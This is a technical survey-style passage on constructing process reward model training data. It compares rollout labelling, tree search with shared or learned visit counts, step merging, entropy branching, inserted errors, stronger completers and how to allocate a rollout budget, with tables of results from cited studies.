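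This choice makes sense for training a policy, where a single correct solution to a hard problem is valuable. It would work poorly for labeling first errors, because a sound prefix with a 1% success rate fails an eight-rollout test 92% of the time.

### Reasons to prefer common mistakes

Frequent mistakes can be more useful to collect than rare ones. *Learning from Contrasts* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples wrong paths in proportion to their visits, because it treats the number of visits as a sign of how strongly the model prefers a path. A path with 30 visits is ten times as likely to enter the data as one with three. A stronger model then compares the wrong paths with correct ones and writes new solutions that avoid the mistakes.

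A model trained on 30,000 of these solutions averaged 50.4% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for one trained on 590,000 ordinary correct solutions. However, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to write the new solutions, so the gain may come from GPT-5 mini's greater ability as well as from the choice of mistakes.

Wu and colleagues also favour confident mistakes. When a round of search finds no correct answer, they train the policy on the wrong path where it was least uncertain about its next tokens on average. They report that this worked better on every benchmark than choosing a wrong path at random or taking the least confident one. Both results concern training policies, which may benefit from different examples than PRMs do.

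Rare mistakes deserve more labels when a PRM will select from many solutions or train a policy than when it will score one solution at a time. If it scores single solutions from the same policy, a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 solutions can affect only 0.1% of the scores. If it picks the best of 64 solutions, at least one contains the mistake 6% of the time, and a PRM that rated the mistake above all correct work would choose it in those cases. Using the PRM as a reward creates a similar risk, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the PRM overrates.

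### Rewordings that count as new branches

To favour unfamiliar states, a search needs to recognise familiar ones in new words. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, argue that ordinary visit counts fail at this. They examine UCT, a standard selection rule, which chooses the branch *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{N_a}}$$

*Q*(*a*) is the average result from the branch, *N*ₐ is its number of visits and *N* is the number of visits to its parent. (The published rule adds a tiny constant to *N*ₐ to avoid division by zero.)

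In one of Zhang and colleagues' trees, branch A has eight visits, while B and C have one each. A and B solve the problem by the same substitution and arrive at the same quadratic equation. C uses a different algebraic identity. UCT gives B and C the same exploration bonus, 2.8 times A's, although B would mostly repeat A's work. Zhang and colleagues call this problem *count fragmentation*.

They prove how costly it can be in a simplified setting without a tree. A learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions. The actions form groups, and all actions in a group have the same distribution of rewards, like different wordings of one strategy. The best action is in a group of its own. The cost is the *regret*, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. If group *g* has *m*₍g₎ actions and its average reward is Δ₍g₎ below the best, the regret after *T* choices grows as

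$$2\ln T\sum_g \frac{m_g}{\Delta_g} \quad \text{with separate counts, and} \quad 2\ln T\sum_g \frac{1}{\Delta_g} \quad \text{with shared counts}$$

If every inferior strategy has *m* wordings, keeping separate counts therefore multiplies the leading term of the lost reward by *m*. With one inferior strategy in five wordings, a reward gap of 0.5 and 1,000 choices, the formulas imply about 276 choices of that strategy with separate counts and 55 with shared ones. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for trees, where the lost reward adds up along the best path.

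The theorem applies to very long searches with a fixed set of actions and a known grouping. A language model can keep producing new wordings, and the experiments allowed at most 24 rounds of search per problem in training and 128 in testing. The factor of *m* therefore indicates the direction of the effect, but probably not its size in practice.

### Learning a count that similar branches share

The proposed remedy replaces the visit count with an estimate from a small network. Each time the search meets a piece of reasoning, the program flips 20 virtual coins and records each as +1 or −1. The network learns to predict the flips from the language model's internal representation of the text. After one visit, it can simply reproduce them. After *n* visits with new flips each time, its best prediction *f* is their average, which moves towards zero:

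$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} f_i^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

Inverting this number gives an estimate of *n*. Because the network's input is the internal representation instead of the exact text, similar passages should receive similar estimates. To score a whole branch, Zhang and colleagues take the 30% of tokens that look least familiar, discard isolated ones and average the rest.

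They trained two Qwen models to solve math problems with a code tool and tested them on five sets of competition problems. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over 16 solutions per problem. DAPO is a training method that uses independently sampled solutions.

| Training | Search in the test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | None | 21.63 | 51.96 |
| Tree search, visit counts | None | 22.33 | 53.29 |
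| Tree search, learned counts | None | 24.25 | 54.00 |
| DAPO | Visit counts | 27.54 | 59.67 |
| Tree search, visit counts | Visit counts | 27.83 | 62.13 |
| Tree search, learned counts | Visit counts | 29.00 | 63.79 |
| Tree search, learned counts | Learned counts | 32.79 | 66.50 |

Using learned counts in both training and testing raised accuracy by 4.96 and 4.37 percentage points over standard tree search. Changing only the test counts, with the same trained model, accounts for 3.79 and 2.71 of those points. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, learned counts reduced generated text by 42% and 22%, but the time per solution hardly changed.

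Gains were smaller on questions that the models answered by searching Wikipedia, at 2.26 points with a Qwen model and 1.71 with a Llama model. Trees for these questions averaged 1.82 effective branches at the first level, compared with 4.05 in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing counts helps less when there are fewer competing branches.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from recognising rewordings, because the method also uses the learned counts to choose the least familiar solutions for training. When the search used ordinary visit counts and the learned counts were used only to choose solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 30.63%, a gain of 2.80 points out of the full method's 4.96. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only 0.04 points from the same change.

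The network also stops learning before the test, so its estimates reflect the reasoning encountered in training. Visiting one branch no longer raises the count for a reworded version of it in the same tree. The improvement in the test must therefore come from favoring reasoning that was unfamiliar in training, not from counting visits more accurately during that search.

In direct checks, the learned counts were weakly related to meaning. Two separate embedding models were used to measure how similar pairs of branches were in meaning, and the correlation with similarity in counts was between 0.25 and 0.36. In another check, 16 updates on one branch raised the count of a sibling with the same approach by 5.5% and lowered that of a sibling with a different approach by 3.2%. Both changes are in the right direction, but a true shared count would rise much more after 16 visits.

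Zhang and colleagues studied policy training and problem solving rather than first-error labels, but their criticism also applies to OmegaPRM, which likewise keeps a separate visit count for each exact prefix. In the earlier example with 16 total visits, an unvisited prefix scored 1.017 and the bare problem scored 0.995. Suppose that prefix rewords one the algorithm has already visited three times. If the two shared a count, the prefix's bonus would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 and its score to 0.642, so the algorithm would choose the rollout from the bare problem instead. Their experiments don't test whether such changes would improve a PRM.

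### How many branches are duplicates

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, measured how often a search generates equivalent steps, such as "3+4=7" and "4+3=7". They sampled two, three, five or ten next steps from each of 1,000 nodes in trees for grade-school problems, then grouped the steps by meaning. The average number of steps per group rose linearly with the number of samples. If this trend continues, the number of groups levels off, and further samples mostly repeat steps already in the tree. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the more general point that paths become less diverse as search effort increases.

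Merging equivalent steps saves a lot of computation. In Monte Carlo tree search at test time, it had these effects:

| Test set | Tokens per problem | Tokens after merging | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy after merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10,700 | 3,030 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| GSM-Plus (varied GSM8K problems) | 14,100 | 3,430 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| MATH500 | 59,000 | 20,300 | 37.4 | 38.0 |

Accuracy barely changed while the text shrank by about two thirds or more, which suggests that much of the original search was redundant. Beam search saved far less text because it always expands a fixed number of nodes. These trees were built to answer questions, guided by a trained verifier, so OmegaPRM's trees may contain more or less duplication.

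Merging is riskier when the aim is to label errors. Wang and colleagues found that the standard model they used to compare sentences often ignored differences in numbers. Such a model might merge "52 rolls fill 12 bags" with "52 rolls fill 13 bags", combining the baker's mistake with its correction. Further training on pairs of mathematical steps raised the correlation between the model's similarity scores and human judgements from 0.46 to 0.88 on grade-school steps, but only from 0.41 to 0.66 on competition steps.

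One of their ways to create these training pairs could also help with labelling. It swaps two steps and measures how much the probability of the following text changes. If the policy would continue almost identically after either step, the steps count as equivalent. The next calculation should be different after 12 bags than after 13 bags, so this test would probably treat them as different. A developer could also share only the visit counts between similar prefixes and keep their labels separate. A wrong match would then waste some of the search without corrupting the training data.

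### Trees compared with independent samples

Several groups have compared tree search with independent sampling, but mostly by measuring the accuracy of the resulting model. *TreeRPO* (2025) compares a tree-based training method with GRPO, which scores groups of independently sampled solutions against one another. After 360 training steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the tree-based method scored 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher on four mathematical test sets.

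Wu and colleagues report a larger efficiency gain. Their model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 62.95% on mathematical benchmarks with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extended training without tree search. They argue that the search covers reasoning that direct rollouts miss. But the policy generates every step in their trees, so the search can only make such reasoning more likely to appear within the budget. Their method also scores individual steps, stores correct solutions for reuse and concentrates on hard problems, any of which could raise accuracy without increasing coverage.

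Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from standard tree search. Compared with DAPO, it added 0.70 and 1.33 points when the trained models answered without search, and 0.29 and 2.46 points when they used search during testing.

Independent sampling also competes well with tree search at test time. On MATH500, Wang and colleagues obtained 37.2% by sampling ten solutions and weighting their votes with verifier scores, and 37.4% with Monte Carlo tree search. The difference is one problem, and the tree search generated 24 times as much text. On grade-school problems, tree search scored 83.8% compared with 81.7% for sampling, but generated 13 times as much text.

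*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists Monte Carlo tree search among the developers' unsuccessful attempts. They had the model divide its answers into parts and used a value model to guide the search over them. They found that text has an exponentially larger search space than chess. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, also describes their limit on the number of extensions per node. The limit kept the search manageable but could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, a solution that looks better than its neighbours but isn't the best available.

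The DeepSeek developers also found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to guide each step. They concluded that tree search can improve answers when a suitable value model already exists, but that repeated self-improvement through search remains difficult. They added that their failure does not prove the approach impossible.

Only part of this experience applies to first-error labels. OmegaPRM does not need a value model, but its limit of eight rollouts per prefix has a drawback similar to that of DeepSeek's limit on extensions. If none of the eight rollouts contains an unusual step, the algorithm has no branch from which to explore that step.

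### A way to measure coverage

None of these comparisons measures how many types of first error a labelled dataset contains. Luo and colleagues report the number of labels, the lengths of the steps and the accuracy of the PRM, but no measure of coverage. The branch counts from Zhang and colleagues come closer, but they describe the opening choices in a search, not the mistakes that follow. A direct test could run as follows:

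1. Choose 50 problems that the policy solves about half the time, and sample 6,000 independent solutions to each. This gives about 3,000 wrong solutions per problem, enough to see a mistake that occurs in one wrong solution in 1,000 with a probability of 95%.
2. Use a judging model to find and describe the first error in each wrong solution, and group the descriptions into types. Two errors belong together if they make the same false claim at the same stage of the reasoning, whatever the wording. Human annotators check a sample of the groups.
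3. Collect first-error data on the same problems with binary search on new independent solutions, with OmegaPRM and with a version of OmegaPRM that shares counts between rewordings. Give each method the same number of generated tokens.
4. Have the same judge locate and classify the errors in all three datasets without knowing which method produced them. This prevents differences in label accuracy from looking like differences in coverage.
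5. Calculate the share of error types that each method found, separately for common, uncommon and rare types.

The reference sample would contain 300,000 solutions. Luo and colleagues' settings allow up to about 38 million rollouts for 12,000 problems, so the sampling would take little compute by comparison. Reading and grouping about 150,000 wrong solutions would take more work than the sampling.

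The results should include two measures, because they can rank the methods differently. Suppose the reference sample contains five types of error, with these shares of all wrong solutions:

| Error type | Share of wrong solutions | Found by method X | Found by method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 25% | Yes | No |
| C | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 4% | No | Yes |
| E | 1% | No | Yes |

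Method X found three of the five types of mistake, but those three account for 95% of the wrong solutions. Method Y found four, which account for 75%. X would suit a PRM that scores ordinary solutions from this policy. Y covers rare mistakes better but misses a common one, so a developer might combine the two datasets.

Even 3,000 wrong solutions will miss some types of error. A formula by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates the share of the policy's future errors that will belong to these missing types, by dividing the number of types that appear exactly once by the total number of errors. If 15 types appear once among 3,000 errors, the share is about 0.5%. The formula assumes independent samples, so it works for the reference set but not for a tree, where many rollouts share a prefix. A reference set from one policy also misses mistakes that only other models or people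 make.

Better coverage matters only if it improves the PRM's performance. To test this, a developer could remove every example of one error type from the training data, replace them with the same number of other examples and retrain the PRM. If the PRM still locates errors of that type, it has learned to recognise them from related errors, and searching for rare examples would add little. If its accuracy on that type falls sharply, gaps in coverage are a weakness, and the developer can estimate how many labelled examples it takes to close one.

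## Ways to reach states the policy seldom produces

If gaps in coverage weaken a PRM, a developer can fill them by having other models write some of the solutions, branching the search at chosen points, or using a program to insert errors. The developer can also have a stronger model complete the rollouts, or train the policy further to make its output more varied. Learned visit counts and splitting, by contrast, only change how often a dataset includes what the policy already writes.

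### Sampling from several models

A mistake that one model makes once in 1,000 solutions may be common in another model's solutions. Sampling from the second model then finds it without a deep search.

For Epic50k, Sun and colleagues generated solutions with Llama 3 8B for the two easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, and with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B for the other three. As a result, 1,000 of the 3,500 problems had solutions from only one model. To find the least similar solutions to each problem, they turned each solution into a list of numbers and compared the directions of the lists, a measure called *cosine similarity*. The PRM trained on Epic50k did well at choosing among solutions by Gemma and Phi models, which belong to other families. But Sun and colleagues did not train a PRM on solutions from a single model, so their results don't show how much the mix of models contributed.

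Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) tested the selection rule more directly in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*. They had three models write 32 solutions each to the same 3,500 problems, then built one dataset from the least similar solutions and another from those with the highest uncertainty scores. Each dataset had 40,000 examples, labelled by the same method. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the high-uncertainty solutions had an average F1 of 40.3, compared with 36.7 for the PRM trained on the least similar ones, and it scored higher on all four parts of the test.

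It is doubtful that uncertainty explains the difference. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i*, the published score for a solution is

$$u = -\sum_i z_i \ln z_i, \qquad z_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Dividing by the sum removes the model's overall confidence from the score. A 400-token solution scores ln 400, or about 6.0, whether every token has a probability of 0.9 or 0.3. A 200-token solution scores 5.3 in both cases. If the code follows the formula, the rule mainly selects long solutions, which may contain more varied mistakes or just more steps to learn from.

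Selection takes little sampling compared with labelling. Han and colleagues sampled about eight solutions for each one they kept, then needed about 67 rollouts to label each wrong solution. A larger drawback is that some of the added mistakes may be ones that only another model makes. If a PRM will only score one policy's solutions, labelling those mistakes uses up rollouts without improving the PRM's scores.

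Training on a mix of models' solutions can also teach the PRM to recognise which model produced a solution. If one model supplies most of the wrong solutions, the PRM can use that model's phrasing to predict the label. Sampling the models equally doesn't prevent this. Han and colleagues gave each model the same number of attempts, but Llama produced half of the final examples and Mistral a fifth. A developer can detect the problem by measuring the PRM's accuracy separately on each model's solutions. A PRM that relies on style will do worse on each of these sets than on the mixture.

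### Branching where the model is uncertain

*Entropy* measures how widely a language model spreads its probabilities *P*ᵥ over the possible next tokens *v*:

$$H = -\sum_v P_v \ln P_v$$

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution, measured in nats, is zero when the model is certain, 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens and 1.10 when it is split evenly among three. A search can start a new branch wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold.

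Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, built a PRM dataset by branching at high-entropy tokens. At each token with an entropy above 1.0, their program starts two branches, one with the most likely token and one with the second most likely. Between branch points, it always writes the most likely token. They use the final answers to label the pieces between branch points. They produced about 1.42 million training examples from 7,500 MATH problems, with up to 100 solutions per problem.

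Forced branching can reach combinations that ordinary sampling seldom produces. Suppose a solution has five branch points and the second choice has a probability of 0.2 at each. Ordinary sampling takes all five second choices about once in 3,100 solutions. A complete five-level tree contains 32 solutions, including that one.

The same rule cannot reach some other states because it never takes a third choice or branches where the policy is confidently wrong. A 50/50 split between "12" and "13" after "52 rolls fill" would still give an entropy of 0.69, too low to start a branch, so the tree would contain only one of the two.

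Branching also changes what a soft label means. Suppose the policy takes a correct branch 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, but the tree contains equally many solutions from each. The policy's success rate before the branch is 0.9, while only half of the solutions in the tree are correct. The plain fraction of correct solutions therefore understates the success rate, so a developer who wants soft labels should weight each branch by its probability.

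Cao and colleagues compared their PRM with their own versions of Math-Shepherd, which uses independently sampled solutions, and OmegaPRM. They used ProcessBench, but only to test whether each PRM could tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and not whether it could locate the first error. The percentages of correct verdicts were:

| PRM size | Test set | Math-Shepherd | OmegaPRM | Entropy branching |
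|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | GSM8K | 74.5 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| 72 billion | MATH | 77.8 | 79.8 | 88.4 |
| 72 billion | OlympiadBench | 71.0 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| 7 billion | GSM8K | 57.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| 7 billion | MATH | 62.9 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| 7 billion | OlympiadBench | 53.6 | 51.3 | 51.7 |

Half of the solutions in each test set were correct, so random guessing would score 50%. Entropy branching clearly improved the large PRM. The small one accepted only about 13% of the correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Cao and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity and an imbalance in the labels. A developer with a 7-billion-parameter PRM therefore has little reason to expect a benefit from entropy branching.

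They compared entropy branching directly with ordinary sampling on answering questions. With the large PRM choosing among the solutions, entropy branching reached 57.4% on MATH with 2,988 tokens per problem, and ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reached 57.2% with 4,338. On OlympiadBench, entropy branching reached 21.7% with 1,107 tokens, and ordinary sampling reached 19.4% with 1,655. Branches that share a prefix use fewer tokens, but these results don't show whether the branches contain more kinds of mistake.

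Branching at high-entropy tokens may not lead to different reasoning states. Cao and colleagues found that branches cluster near the start of solutions and often begin at words such as "then", "if", "thus" and "so". They regard these words as turning points in the logic, but replacing "thus" with "so" may change only the wording. *TreeAdv* (2026), which uses entropy to train policies, reports that spaces, brackets and formatting commands can also have high entropy, although branching there rarely changes the meaning. It prohibits branching at a list of tokens, and Cao and colleagues also exclude some symbols. A quick check is to compare the next calculation in each of 50 pairs of branches. If most pairs make the same calculation, the tree is growing without adding reasoning states.

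Han and colleagues also used uncertainty to choose which steps to test. Their search starts at the step where the score rises most and stops at the first tested step that fails. On the same 1,500 solutions, this took 1,498 tests, compared with 3,144 for adaptive binary search. But a failed test shows only that the solution went wrong at or before that step. If the first error came earlier, the method labels that wrong step as correct. A PRM trained on these labels still scored 40.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.7 for one trained on binary search labels for the same solutions and 23.5 for one trained on randomly placed errors.

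### Inserting errors on purpose

If a program inserts a mistake into a solution, the developer already knows its position and needs no rollouts to label it. In the baker's problem, a program could subtract the 8 burnt rolls from every tray in step 2 and recalculate the later steps. The developer can produce as many examples of this mistake as the dataset needs, even if the policy rarely makes it.

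Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, developed this idea for logic problems. Their method has four stages:

1. A program builds a chain of logical steps from templates, and an automatic prover checks that each step follows from earlier ones.
2. The program chooses a step and inserts an error that suits its template. For example, where exactly one of two statements must be true, the faulty step gives both the same truth value.
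3. The prover confirms that the faulty conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps, and the program recalculates everything after it. For faults in the structure of the argument, such as using a fact before deriving it, the program checks the order of the steps instead.
4. A language model translates the correct and faulty chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background for both.

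The two chains are identical up to the error, so the PRM can compare a valid and an invalid step after the same prefix. Some faulty chains still reach the right conclusion, including one that uses a fact it never derived. Binary search skips such solutions, so inserted errors can provide examples that more rollouts would not.

Chi and Wang trained PRMs on 20,000 examples and used them to choose among eight solutions to problems from seven logic datasets. Scoring with the trained PRMs instead of the untrained models raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% with a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% with a Qwen model. The advantage over a vote among the eight solutions is less certain. Chi and Wang report an average of 57.4% for the vote with Llama, but the seven individual scores they list average 60.9%, higher than the PRM's 59.1%.

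Transfer to mathematics was weak. On ProcessBench, the Llama PRM's average F1 rose from 4.1 without the data to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Zhang and colleagues' PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's noisy rollout labels scored 28.9. The gap may come from the change of subject or from any artificiality in the inserted errors, and Chi and Wang did not test such errors in mathematical solutions.

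Inserted errors may not resemble natural ones. Three confusions between "and", "or" and "exactly one of" account for 54% of Chi and Wang's training set. That share results from the templates and the researchers' balancing, not from how often models make these mistakes. Another 6% of the errors are steps that repeat an established conclusion. These steps are locally valid, and most human annotators would probably accept them. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors models make in open-ended reasoning. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot. In the agent logs that Deng and colleagues tested, judges using binary search located inserted errors about twice as often as natural ones, though the two sets of logs also differed in other ways.

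A developer can compare inserted errors with the policy's own first errors by calculating the probability the policy assigns to each. If the inserted errors are far less probable, the PRM can learn to reject improbable text without checking the logic. It would then have high accuracy on new inserted errors but low accuracy on natural errors marked by humans. Inserted errors are therefore best used to supplement natural ones, especially when the dataset lacks a known type of mistake.

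### Using a stronger completer on hard problems

Some states are missing from the labels because the completer can't test them. Han and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500 from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model, which never reached the reference answer on about 100 of the problems. If that model were the completer, nearly all wrong solutions to those problems would be capability gaps, in which binary search can't locate the error. A stronger completer could make many of the prefixes testable, except where the reference answer or the answer checker is at fault.

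The same ability lets it repair more mistakes. Suppose the ordinary completer succeeds from sound prefixes 2% of the time and from flawed ones 0.5% of the time, while a stronger one manages 50% and 20%. The false-verdict formulas then give these results, with the last column showing how often binary search finds the right step when an eight-step solution goes wrong at step 6:

| Completer and rule | Sound prefix fails | Flawed prefix passes | Search finds the right step |
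|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, any success in 8 | 85% | 4% | 2% |
| Stronger, any success in 8 | 0.4% | 83% | 17% |
| Stronger, more than half the bare problem's rate in 48 | Under 0.1% | 15% | 85% |

The search almost always stops too early with the ordinary completer, and switching to the stronger one without changing anything else usually makes it stop too late. The relative threshold makes the stronger completer useful but requires six times as many rollouts. Another option is to filter out self-corrected rollouts, as in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. Running more rollouts with the ordinary completer is a poor substitute because it would need about 150 per test to reduce false failures to 5%.

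The stronger completer also measures its own chance of success instead of the policy's. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the two sources of error that result. Let *r* be the PRM's score for a prefix, *q*₁ the success rate of the model that completed the training rollouts and *q*₂ that of the model now using the PRM:

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

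The first term is the PRM's own prediction error, and the second comes from the change of model. In the example, a PRM that perfectly predicts the stronger completer's success would rate a sound prefix 0.5 when the policy's chance of success is 0.02. The paper tested such a change on problems with images, using a weak model for the new rollouts, and found that the PRM's scores were too high, especially on problems unlike its training data. The mismatch matters most when the PRM guides the policy through unfinished solutions, and less when the labels only mark whether each step is correct.

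A model with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times the computation per token, so a developer could reserve the stronger completer for problems that the ordinary one solves at most once in 32 attempts. If a successful rollout rejects the previous step and redoes it, that is a warning sign that the step may be wrong despite the success. In a tree search, the developer should record which model wrote each stored rollout, because later searches would otherwise attribute the stronger model's mistakes to the policy.

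### Training the policy on more varied solutions

The methods so far leave the policy unchanged. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, tried to widen the range of what the policy can produce. They studied the common practice of training a model first on written solutions and then by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

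Fixed rules convert the text of each written solution into a *fingerprint*, a list of numbers that records which kinds of step occur, where they occur and which follow which. To build a diverse training set, a program groups solutions with similar fingerprints, then repeatedly picks, within each group, the solution farthest from those already chosen. A comparison set of the same size comes from one dense region of the same pool. Selecting from 2.1 million solutions took about three hours on ordinary processors.

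Two versions of an open model with 7 billion parameters received identical reinforcement learning after training on written solutions, but only one version's solutions had been selected for diversity. On puzzles of types missing from the written solutions, that version solved 16.9 percentage points more in at least one of eight attempts. On the full test, it solved 1,133 questions that the other version missed and missed only 53 that the other solved. Diverse selection still added 3.4 to 6.2 points on mathematical problems when one model wrote every candidate solution, so the effect did not depend on having several writers.

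The gain is large partly because the other training set was deliberately narrow. In tests on three public collections, where the alternatives included random selection, the diverse sets improved average scores by a relative 1.2% to 10.8%.

Before reinforcement learning, they sampled eight solutions to each of 64 math problems and counted the problems with both correct and wrong answers. This count matters for rollout labels because these are the problems that can supply wrong solutions and also pass a rollout test at the start. The share was 54.7% (35 problems) after diverse training, 46.9% (30) after narrow training and 51.6% (33) before either. The differences amount to only a few problems, so they are suggestive at best.

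Zhang and colleagues measured final answers and did not test step labels. All the training solutions were correct, and the study doesn't report whether the wrong solutions the model wrote after training contained more varied mistakes. Retraining also makes older labels less representative, because the new policy may no longer make the old mistakes. If the deployed model will stay as it is, a retrained copy is in effect another generator, with the same risk of adding mistakes that the PRM will never have to score. A developer should therefore compare the types of error the original and retrained models make on a few dozen problems before relabelling a whole dataset.

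### Splitting 10,000 rollouts

Suppose a developer has a small dataset and can run 10,000 more rollouts. They can use them on new problems, on other generators' solutions to existing problems, or on deeper trees. The rollout counts below assume solutions of 16 pieces and eight rollouts per test, so a complete search takes 32 rollouts. Sampling a new solution also counts as one rollout.

- **New problems.** The policy attempts each problem eight times. If half of the problems give both correct and wrong answers, one usable problem costs 16 attempts. Searching one wrong solution brings the total to 48 rollouts per located error.
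- **New generators.** Another model writes eight solutions to an existing problem, and the developer searches the two wrong ones least like those already in the dataset. This costs 72 rollouts for two errors, or 36 each.
- **Deeper trees.** A stored wrong rollout with four new pieces takes two tests, or 16 rollouts per located error.

This split gives the same number of errors from each source:

| Use | Rollouts | Located errors |
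|---|---|---|
| 100 new problems | 4,800 | 100 |
| New generators on 50 existing problems | 3,600 | 100 |
| Deeper trees | 1,600 | 100 |

Using the whole budget on trees would locate 625 errors if there were enough stored rollouts, but they would come from problems the dataset already covers. New problems receive almost half of the budget because effective sample size depends more on the number of problems than on the number of labels per problem. Inserted errors need no rollouts, so a developer can add them separately.

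The first 2,000 rollouts can serve as a pilot, divided in the same proportions. They locate about 20 errors from each source, and a person or a judging model then sorts these into types. Suppose the pilot finds the following types that were missing from the dataset:

| Use | Pilot rollouts | New error types | New types per 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | 960 | 12 | 12.5 |
| New generators | 720 | 4 | 5.6 |
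| Deeper trees | 320 | 4 | 12.5 |

The generators mostly repeat known mistakes, so the developer could cut their remaining 2,880 rollouts to 720 and spend the other 2,160 on 45 more new problems. The trees did as well per rollout as the new problems, but they will probably run out of new error types sooner because they share a fixed set of problems. With only 20 errors per source, a difference between four and six new types would be too small to justify a change.

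Other pilot results would change the split in different ways:

- If far fewer than half of the new problems give mixed answers, each located error costs more. At one in five, the cost rises from 48 to 72 rollouts, and the developer should choose problems closer to the policy's ability before buying more of them.
- If another generator finds many new types but the policy never makes those mistakes, its share should grow only if the PRM will score other models too.
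- If most tree branches repeat the same calculation in new words, the tree's share should shrink. It should grow if new problems with reliable answers are hard to find.
- If many steps count as correct because of one or two successes in eight, the labels need attention before the coverage does. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that such labels are the least reliable positive ones, and proposes averaging the estimates of a solution's positive steps to judge the whole solution. Low averages on hard problems are a reason to move rollouts to a stronger completer, with a stricter test. At ten times the cost per rollout, 1,000 ordinary rollouts would pay for only 100 of these, or two tests of 48.
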